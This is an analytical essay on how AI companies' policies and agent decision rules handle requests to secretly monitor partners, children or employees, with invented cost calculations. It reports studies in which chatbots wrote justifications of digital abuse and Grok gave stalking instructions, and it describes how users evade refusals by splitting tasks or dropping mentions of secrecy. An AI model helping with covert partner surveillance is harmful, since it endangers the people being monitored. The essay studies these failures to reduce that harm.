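The Model Spec also makes an exception that could help someone who already has another person's data. Suppose the boyfriend copies six months of his girlfriend's messages into ChatGPT and asks whom she writes to most. Under the exception, the assistant should generally comply with limited requests to summarise or analyse material the user supplies, and assume he has the right to supply it. OpenAI reasons that a new version of content the user already has adds little danger. That is plausible for a translation but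 less so for surveillance, because a man with thousands of messages may never find the important one without help.

The exception covers information and not actions, so it wouldn't allow an agent to log in to her account and fetch the messages. If he admitted taking the messages unlawfully, the rule on illicit behaviour could also apply.

OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should act only within a scope it has agreed with the user, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. If a man asks an agent to secretly monitor his girlfriend, these principles protect him from an agent that does more than he wanted. They don't require her agreement, so she must rely on the rules about privacy and illicit behaviour. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, but the main changes it listed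 did not concern surveillance.

The Model Spec treats text from websites, files and tools as information without authority, so the agent doesn't have to follow instructions it finds on her phone either. If it found a message in which she told her boyfriend to stop tracking her, it would not have to obey her as it obeys a user, but it could still treat the message as strong evidence that she did not consent.

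### Anthropic: "without notification or consent"

Anthropic comes closest to naming covertness in a rule for agents. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) forbids using agents to monitor or track people's online activities, behaviour or movements "without notification or consent". The ban may apply only when notification and consent are both missing, since in ordinary English someone who goes out "without a hat or coat" has neither. But Anthropic may mean that the monitoring party must both notify people and get their consent.

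| Case | If both must be missing | If either may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Girlfriend doesn't know about the tracking | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Girlfriend knows, but agreed only under threat | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Ten-year-old knows, but objects | Not covered | Forbidden, unless a parent can consent for him |
| Woman with epilepsy knows and agrees | Not covered | Not covered |

The first reading matches the Coalition Against Stalkerware's definition and has the same gap, because a boyfriend could avoid the ban by telling his girlfriend about the tracking. The second reading protects her, but could also stop a mother from using an agent to find her ten-year-old son.

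Anthropic's general policy suggests that telling the girlfriend about the monitoring would not be enough. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes a ban on tracking a person's physical location, emotional state or communication "without their consent". Anthropic says its rules for agents illustrate the general policy and don't replace it, so an agent would also have to meet the consent requirement.

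A March 2026 clause in the general policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also prohibited violating privacy rights under applicable law, for example by accessing private data unlawfully. Both quotations predate the version dated 12 November 2026, which may word these rules differently.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI reviews police and intelligence uses before approving them. Like the American and German laws on spying devices, these policies treat some official surveillance differently because of who is doing it. A private person who claims to be investigating his wife has no comparable way to get permission.

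Anthropic's guidance for the model itself, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help. It also treats concealment as a warning sign, but as one factor among several, and in a passage about people who use AI to gain or keep illegitimate power over a society. Claude should consider whether such people are acting through a fair process, can be held to account, and are open about what they are doing.

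That passage is about concentrations of power, so citing it as a rule on stalkerware would be a mistake. Its questions would still be useful in a household. A man who openly tells his girlfriend to share her location or move out conceals nothing, but he is coercing her and she has no way to hold him to account.

### Google's policy and the rules side by side

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans using the company's AI to track or monitor people without their consent. Like OpenAI's privacy clause, the ban does not mention secrecy separately. Google's Play store rules for monitoring apps are more detailed, specifying the permitted roles and requiring a persistent notification.

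| Rules | Main test for monitoring | Place of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Authorization | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Private information, and any illicit intent the user reveals | Can be evidence of intent |
| Anthropic's rules for agents | Notification or consent | Lack of notice is part of the prohibition |
| Anthropic's general policy, as Gizmodo quotes it | Consent | Not part of the test |
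| Claude's constitution | Privacy, weighed against other values | One factor, in a passage about power |
| Google's AI policy | Consent | Not part of the test |

An AI agent can observe secrecy more easily than most of the other conditions in these rules. A boyfriend who asks for help monitoring his girlfriend may say that she must not find out, but the agent has only his word that she consented. A company can still sensibly require consent in a contract because it can act on later evidence, such as a complaint from the girlfriend, but the agent has to decide before she can complain.

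### Google's limit on agents that operate a phone

A separate Google rule restricts what an agent from the Play store can do on an Android phone, whatever its user says. The rule covers the Accessibility API, which gives apps access to the phone's accessibility services. Some stalkerware exploits these services to read the screen, and an agent could use them to operate the phone.

Since 28 January 2026, Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) has explicitly barred apps from using this API to initiate, plan and execute actions or decisions autonomously. Google presents this as a clarification of existing rules and explains that such an app could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, or act without the user's knowledge or consent.

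Google's rule restricts a capability, though Google's reasons for it are partly about secrecy. An agent that announced every step on the screen would still break the rule. Restricting the capability makes the rule easier to enforce, as with the ban on apps for tracking a spouse.

Parental control apps and company management software get a limited exception. With a parent's or administrator's authorization, they may use the API to change settings or prevent someone from uninstalling an app. The exception doesn't cover autonomous action, so a mother could not get a Play Store app that used the API to decide on its own what to open on her son's phone.

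The rule doesn't cover sideloaded apps, or an agent that works through a web browser or an online account. Even within the store, an app that serves as the phone's default assistant can request access to text messages and call logs if Google approves that access as part of the app's core function. That makes sense for someone who wants an assistant to read her messages aloud, but, as with Apple's consent rules, the man holding his girlfriend's phone could grant the permissions himself.

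### What ChatGPT's parental controls reveal

OpenAI made a different choice for its own parental controls, which it introduced in September 2025. They work only after a parent and a teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts. One sends an invitation and the other has to accept it, so the teenager knows about the link. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory.

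The parent can't read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI's systems and human reviewers find signs of a serious risk, such as self-harm, the company may alert the parent, but it shares only what the parent needs to protect the teenager. This resembles the emergency-only agreement on tracking that Choukas-Bradley recommended. Keeping conversations private also limits the harm if a controlling boyfriend persuades his girlfriend to link her account to his, since he would not see what she writes.

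Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. Levy and Schneier criticised Apple for a similar notice because it could endanger an abused partner. Notifying a parent is easier to defend because the parent is responsible for the child, although some teenagers also have reason to fear a parent.

OpenAI also limits what a teenager can hide with ChatGPT's help. Under its principles for users aged 13 to 17, added to the Model Spec in December 2025, the model should not help conceal harm and should encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. If the fourteen-year-old in the grooming example asked for help hiding the man's messages from her mother, the model should decline and encourage her to tell a trusted adult. If she did, that adult could learn of the danger without secretly reading her phone.

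### What tests of behaviour would have to show

AI systems may not follow these rules when they respond to real requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude and the constitution. No published study appears to have given a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether they ask it to keep the monitoring hidden. There is therefore no good estimate of how much a request for secrecy changes the refusal rate, or whether the change is larger for monitoring a partner than for monitoring a child or an employee.

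If a journalist asks a chatbot to help track a girlfriend and publishes the reply, that shows the chatbot can give such a reply, but not how often it would. Even a hundred refusals wouldn't show that secrecy was the cause, because the word "girlfriend" or the kind of data requested might have caused them instead.

Researchers could adapt a method that OpenAI describes on its alignment blog. Each test pairs a prompt with a short rubric that helps a second model judge whether the answer complied with the Model Spec. In one example, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. OpenAI found that such rubrics made grading more accurate with little extra human work.

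For secret monitoring, the prompts could name a partner, a ten-year-old or an employee, and say that this person knows about the monitoring, say that they must not find out, or say neither. That gives nine versions of each request. The researchers would have to keep the data, the reason and the tone the same, and repeat each version many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. They would also need to ask for secrecy in several ways, since a model might react to the word "secretly" but miss a request to turn off the monitoring notice on the person's phone.

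The versions in which the person knows about the monitoring matter as much as the others. Without them, a model that refused every request about another person's location would seem to protect the girlfriend very well, even though it would be useless to the mother whose son had missed the bus.

Testers also need to check what an agent does, preferably on a simulated phone with invented people. The agent might open a woman's location history and then tell her boyfriend that it can't help with secret tracking. A grader who read only the reply would count that as a refusal.

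## Secrecy as a decision rule for agents, tested on cases and numbers

Anyone who tests how an agent handles secret monitoring first has to decide which responses are right. An agent that refuses to help a man secretly track his girlfriend is clearly right. But if it applies the same rule to a woman who wants to hide copies of her husband's threats from him, its refusal leaves her worse off. A decision rule is a fixed link between something the agent can observe and how it responds. Whether secrecy can work as one depends on how many requests of each kind the agent gets and on what it does instead of refusing.

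### Three candidate rules

A developer could give an agent any of these rules:

1. The *refusal rule*: refuse whenever the user asks to keep the task secret from another person.
2. The *weighing rule*: treat a request for secrecy as evidence of abuse, and weigh it with everything else in the request.
3. The *visibility rule*: do the task only in a form that the monitored person can see.

The main advantage of the refusal rule is that arguing doesn't change the outcome. The boyfriend may claim that his girlfriend is ill, or that she agreed last week, but the agent doesn't consider his reasons, so he gains nothing by inventing them. Anthropic lists similar advantages of fixed rules in its guidance for Claude. They make the model's behaviour easier to predict, violations easier to spot, and the model harder to manipulate. Anthropic thinks such rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly,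 when the model's judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would reward manipulation. Secret monitoring of a partner arguably meets all three conditions. Anthropic still prefers judgement for most decisions, and none of the absolute prohibitions in its guidance is about one private person watching another.

Under the weighing rule, the agent can consider secrecy along with everything else it knows. Keeping a birthday present secret for two days is very weak evidence of abuse, while keeping a wife's location reports secret from her is strong evidence. The agent can also refuse a man who doesn't ask for secrecy but mentions that he has threatened his wife. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. It adds that Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one user in a million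 would misuse them, and that other tasks are acceptable even if most users mean harm, because the help would be of little use to them.

Users can also lie about their reasons. Anthropic points out that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result. This assigns blame fairly but does not protect the girlfriend.

Weighing also requires steady judgement, and some evidence suggests that AI systems judge requests about partners too leniently. For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch gave six systems 1,600 prompts each in December 2025. The prompts asked for short messages in which an abuser justifies digital abuse, such as tracking or threats, to the victim. Four systems, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

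The researchers then used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim, for example as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT wrote the message 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. These ratios wouldn't hold for requests in general, because the researchers favoured scenarios in which systems had already complied. But the full set of prompts shows the same pattern, with Claude complying with 30 of the 320 prompts about a wife or live-in partner and one of the 320 about a stranger. Claude also complied with 9.25% of prompts about monitoring, compared with at most 1.75% for the other kinds of abuse.

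The study has not yet passed peer review, and it tested written justifications rather than agents' actions. Still, these systems seem to weigh intimacy wrongly. Being close to a woman gives a man more opportunity to monitor her, but it doesn't give him any more right to do it secretly.

Another result from the same study supports fixed rules. When the researchers began each prompt with a short statement that supporting digital abuse would count as harmful under an EU directive, all six systems refused almost everything. But every prompt was abusive, so the study can't show how many legitimate requests such a statement would block.

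The visibility rule spares the agent from having to work out what the user intends. The agent sets up location sharing between the boyfriend and girlfriend only if her phone will show that the sharing is on. He can't get around the rule by leaving out the word "secretly".

The rule also helps third parties, whom the makers of agents often overlook. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed a collection of material about AI agents and found clear effects on third parties in 30 items, but those people rarely got notice of what an agent had done or a way to challenge it. The paper argues that a user's consent isn't enough to make changing someone else's life legitimate. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, treats the deception of outsiders as a separate risk, and one of its criteria is whether an agent discloses its identity. An agent that texted the girlfriend in her boyfriend's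 name to find out where she was would fail that criterion.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show what the rules depend on, not how common abuse is.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to monitor someone, and 100 of these requests are abusive. Suppose also that 80% of the abusive requests and 10% of the others are for secret monitoring.

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total | Chance of abuse |
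|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for secrecy | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Doesn't ask for secrecy | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| All requests | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A request for secrecy raises the chance of abuse from 10% to 47% (80 of 170). An agent that follows the refusal rule stops 80 abusive requests and misses 20, but it also blocks 90 legitimate ones, so just over half of the requests it refuses are legitimate.

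Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose helping an abuser is ten times as bad as refusing a legitimate user. If p is the chance that a request is abusive, the expected cost of helping is 10p and the expected cost of refusing is 1 − p. The agent should refuse when

10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9.1%.

A request for secrecy, at 47%, is far above this threshold, but the average request, at 10%, is above it too. An agent that couldn't distinguish requests for secrecy from the rest would have to refuse everyone, including the mother who wants to find her ten-year-old when he misses the bus. An agent that considers secrecy can help the 830 people who didn't ask for it.

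Consider a group of 100 abusers and 900 legitimate users, where helping an abuser counts as 10 points of harm and refusing a legitimate user counts as one. Helping everyone does 1,000 points of harm, and refusing everyone does 900. Refusing only those who ask for secrecy does 290, with 200 from the 20 abusers the agent misses and 90 from the 90 legitimate users it turns away.

Refusing those who ask for secrecy and helping the rest is the best policy if the worse mistake is anywhere from about 1.1 to 40 times as bad as the other, so the result doesn't depend much on the guess that it is ten times as bad.

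The result depends much more on how common abuse is. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were abusive and the other rates stayed the same, eight abusers and 99 legitimate users would ask for secrecy. Abusers would make up 7.5% of that group, which is below the threshold. The refusal rule would then lose 119 points, compared with 100 for helping everyone. An agent that weighs the evidence could help in this case, but only if it had some idea of how common abuse was, and nobody has a good estimate.

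### When abusers learn the rule

The boyfriend doesn't have to tell the agent that he wants secrecy. Suppose abusers learn this and only 20% of them mention wanting secrecy, while legitimate users behave as before.

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for secrecy | 20 | 90 | 110 | 18% |
| Doesn't ask for secrecy | 80 | 810 | 890 | 9.0% |

The agent should still refuse those who ask for secrecy and help the others, but helping the others is now only barely justified, because 9.0% of them are abusers, just under the 9.1% threshold. This policy loses 890 points, compared with 900 for refusing everyone. Before abusers learned the rule, the difference was 610 points instead of 10. If helping an abuser were eleven times as bad as refusing a legitimate user, instead of ten, the agent should refuse all 1,000 requests.

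A company might try to prevent this by keeping its rule secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes how the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended something similar. He thought some acts are acceptable only while they are rare, so people may have to keep quiet about the principle that permits them. But an agent's rule would be hard to keep secret, because a man who gets a refusal can delete the words "without telling her" and try again. Secrecy would also leave the woman with the hidden evidence unsure whether she could ask for help.

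Abusers probably wouldn't all learn to disguise their requests. Some write to an agent in anger, and others see nothing wrong with what they want and so have no reason to hide it. The refusal rule would still stop these people, but more careful abusers would get through.

### Six requests

The example treats secrecy as the agent's only evidence, but real requests contain more. The agent can find it by asking who must not know about the plan, whether telling that person would defeat it, and who gains control over whom.

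| Request | Who must not know? | Would telling them defeat the plan? | Who gains control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise party | The husband | Yes | Nobody |
| Hiding a tracking notice on a partner's phone | The girlfriend | Yes | The boyfriend, over her |
| Nightly location checks on a 15-year-old | The son | Usually not | His mother, who has some authority over him |
| Fraud inquiry | The suspected employee | Probably | The company, over its own accounts |
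| Hidden file of a husband's threats | The husband | Yes, and it might endanger his wife | His wife, over her own safety |
| Openly imposed tracking of a spouse | Nobody | No | The husband, over his wife |

A woman asks an agent to book a room for her husband's surprise fortieth birthday party and not to mention it to him. An agent following the refusal rule would have to decline, which is absurd. The visibility rule would apply only if she also wanted to track his phone that evening so the guests knew when to hide. Even then, she could ask the friend driving him to send a text instead.

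The agent can keep the secret without lying. Anthropic wants Claude to deceive almost none of the people it deals with, but allows it to withhold information. If the husband asks about Saturday, the agent can say that it doesn't discuss other people's plans. This works only if it gives the same answer when nothing is planned. Public authorities give a similar reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a Glomar response, when just confirming that a document exists would reveal too much.

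**The tracking notice.** A man asks an agent to hide the notice on his girlfriend's phone that says her location is being shared. All three rules lead to a refusal, because the notice is there to inform her and the whole task is to hide it. If he says it annoys her, she can ask for the change herself. Anthropic also considers harm that a model causes directly generally worse than harm it facilitates. By that standard, an agent changing her phone would be worse than a chatbot explaining how notices work.

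A mother wants to know each evening where her 15-year-old son is, without his finding out. If she only wants to know that he is safe, she loses nothing by telling him. The visibility rule gives the best result, because the agent can offer her location sharing that her son can see, while the refusal rule would leave her with nothing. If she has a specific fear, such as grooming, the agent would have to consider the conditions for justified secrecy, which takes judgement.

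**The fraud inquiry.** A finance manager asks an agent to compare an employee's expense claims with the company's bank records without alerting the employee, who might destroy her receipts if she knew. Both the refusal rule and a literal reading of the visibility rule would protect her even if she were stealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that a police operation against a local mafia isn't unjust merely because announcing its date would ruin it.

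An agent that weighs the evidence could help with the company's own records but refuse if the manager then asked for the employee's private messages. It also has more evidence about the manager's request than about the boyfriend's, which rests only on his word. The manager's request may come through the company's accounting system, where the agent already has authorised access to the records.

A woman asks an agent to save copies of her husband's threats where he won't find them. Under the refusal rule, she could lose the evidence. The visibility rule shouldn't apply, because she isn't monitoring him, but a badly designed agent might still insist that he be able to see the file.

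Secrecy protects her from pressure, much as a secret ballot protects voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who depend most on others are likely to suffer most from such pressure, which is a reason to keep votes secret. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) presents a private communication system for people in her position. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) studies whether a phone could gather evidence when a partner gets into it.

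The agent could also expose her by accident, for example by saving the file or the conversation in an account her husband can open. *After Tech Harm, Can AI Help Heal?* (Levin, 2026) describes a review of 36 chatbots for survivors of domestic violence. Only a handful had privacy policies, and some saved conversations without clear notice. Before saving anything, the agent should ask her which devices and accounts he can see.

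**The openly tracked spouse.** A man asks an agent to send him his wife's location every hour. He says that she knows and that he will stop paying for her phone if she objects. Neither the refusal rule nor the visibility rule prevents this, because the tracking isn't secret. Only an agent that weighs other evidence could refuse, and only because he mentioned the threat. If he had said only that she knew, that agent would probably have helped him.

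Four of the six plans would probably fail if the other person found out, so asking whether a plan would survive discovery isn't enough to separate the boyfriend from the woman with the evidence file. David Luban suggests a useful refinement, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a plan's failure when it becomes public is a sign of injustice only if what defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The girlfriend would turn off the tracking, and she would be entitled to. The dishonest employee would destroy receipts and the violent husband would destroy evidence, both without justification. The man with the birthday would not be surprised.

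This sorts the four cases correctly, but the agent hears only one side, and an abusive man can say that he is the one collecting evidence. His request may help the agent decide, since an hourly record of his wife's location would give him new information about her, while saving threats he has received would not.

### Secrecy that nobody mentions and tasks in parts

Many people who make abusive requests do not ask for secrecy. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) put 193 questions drawn from online forums and earlier research to four chatbots, and flagged 54 as possibly coming from abusers. In one, the writer asked whether any spyware worked properly on certain iPhone models but said nothing about hiding it.

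Two of the chatbots, Aimee and Ruth, were built to support survivors. They went along with about two thirds of the requests phrased from an abuser's point of view, according to iXBT's *86% ответов ИИ-чат-ботов на вопросы о преследовании и цифровом насилии оказались небезопасными* (2026). This may be because their makers expected only survivors to use them.

Refusing an obviously abusive request is a much easier test. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, reports that xAI's chatbot Grok gave detailed advice when reporters asked openly about stalking an ex, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts. But she notes that a predator is unlikely to describe himself as a stalker, so those refusals are weak evidence of how the four would respond to a man who asked more carefully.

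The agent should therefore consider what the monitored person would see, whether or not the user mentions secrecy. If a man asks for an alert whenever "Anna's phone" leaves home, the agent can check whether Anna will see any sign of the tracking. The visibility rule makes this check routine, but under the other two rules a developer would have to tell the agent to treat hidden monitoring as a request for secrecy even if the user never uses the word.

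A man can also split the task into requests that look harmless because many people make them for ordinary reasons. On Monday he asks how families share their locations, on Tuesday how to reduce the number of notifications on a phone, and on Wednesday for a daily summary of a list of addresses. Anthropic suggests that treating each response as a policy can help a model deal with tasks split up this way. It also says that Claude can stay wary for the rest of a conversation after a user reveals a wish to harm someone. Neither suggestion helps much if the agent no longer has Monday's conversation, or if the man uses a different company's product each day. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a user whom the stricter systems refused could have gone to any of four others that refused almost nothing.

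Unlike a chatbot that only gives advice, an agent that carries out the task must at some point open Anna's account or send her location to the man. If it checks then whose data it is handling and whether she can see what is happening, it doesn't need to have recognised the earlier steps as part of the surveillance. This check won't stop a man who uses the agent only for the harmless steps and does the last one himself.

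### Offering a disclosed version

When a user asks for secret monitoring, the agent could offer to monitor openly instead. His response might suggest whether he needed the secrecy.

This offer is a poor test of intentions for the six requests. The worried mother would probably accept and the man who wants to hide the notice would probably decline, as one would hope. But the woman planning the party, the finance manager and the woman saving evidence would all decline for good reasons. The husband who already tracks his wife openly would accept at once, and the agent would learn nothing about his threat.

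The offer is more useful as a way to help people openly. It gives the mother what she needs, and it suits most requests to track someone's location over time. The finance manager could accept more limited openness. The company could tell all its staff that it sometimes checks expense claims without warning, and show the employee the results before acting on them.

Whether offering a disclosed version reduces harm overall depends on how harmful open monitoring by an abuser is. In the original invented example, 90 legitimate users and 80 abusers asked for secrecy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of those legitimate users and 10 of those abusers accept the offer. Compared with a plain refusal, helping the 60 legitimate users reduces harm by 60 points. If open monitoring is as harmful as hidden monitoring, helping the 10 abusers adds 100 points, and the offer makes things worse.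 If it is half as harmful, helping them adds only 50 points, and the offer is slightly better than refusing. The two options are equal when open monitoring is six tenths as harmful.

The stronger argument for the visibility rule is that it could reduce the harm done by abusers who have learned not to mention secrecy. In the second table, 80 of them got past the refusal rule and caused 800 points of harm. If the agent gave every user only a visible version, those 80 would get open monitoring instead. If open monitoring did half as much harm as hidden monitoring, they would cause 400 points of harm and the total would fall from 890 to 490, even if the agent still refused everyone who asked for secrecy. If open monitoring did as much harm as hidden monitoring, the rule would not reduce the harm these abusers cause.

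Nobody has measured that difference in harm, and it surely varies. A woman who can safely leave is much better off knowing about the tracking, but one who can't leave might be no better off.

An agent could combine the rules by always refusing to hide the signs of monitoring from another adult on her own phone, offering only visible versions of continuous tracking, and using judgement for everything else. The fixed part would cover the request for which excuses are least convincing, and the agent could still help with the surprise party and the evidence file. Protection for the openly tracked wife would still depend on the agent's judgement and on what her husband said.

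### When telling the monitored person causes harm

The visibility rule limits what the agent will do for a user, but it doesn't imply that the agent should contact the monitored person. Suppose the boyfriend asks an agent to hide the tracking notice, and the agent refuses and sends his girlfriend a warning. If he reads her messages, he may see the warning first and blame her for it. The agent may also have misunderstood the situation, and it can't stay to help her.

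Specialists take more care over timing. Levin reports that the Clinic to End Tech Abuse in Manhattan helps survivors plan how to remove an abuser from their accounts before they end the relationship. iXBT advises people to use a device the suspected stalker has never had access to when seeking help. Prakash and colleagues found that 60% of the chatbot responses they assessed omitted critical safety warnings. They also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse, some of whom worried that the chatbots' advice ignored the risk of escalation.

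The agent also shouldn't pretend to hide the monitoring while leaving the notice on. That would deceive the boyfriend, and his girlfriend might suffer for it when he found out. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about not helping, but Claude doesn't have to say why. A short refusal that doesn't mention the girlfriend's rights or accuse him of abuse is probably also the safest response for her.

Sometimes the user claims that telling the monitored person would harm her. A man might say that his girlfriend is suicidal and will hurt herself if she learns that he is tracking her. He may be telling the truth, but an abuser could say the same thing, and the agent can't tell the difference. Accepting the claim as a reason for secrecy would let anyone use it, but simply refusing may leave a woman in danger without help.

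The agent can avoid that choice by helping with the danger he describes instead of the tracking he asked for. It can give him a crisis line number, or help him tell the emergency services where he last saw her and why he is worried. The emergency services can check on her without telling him where she is.
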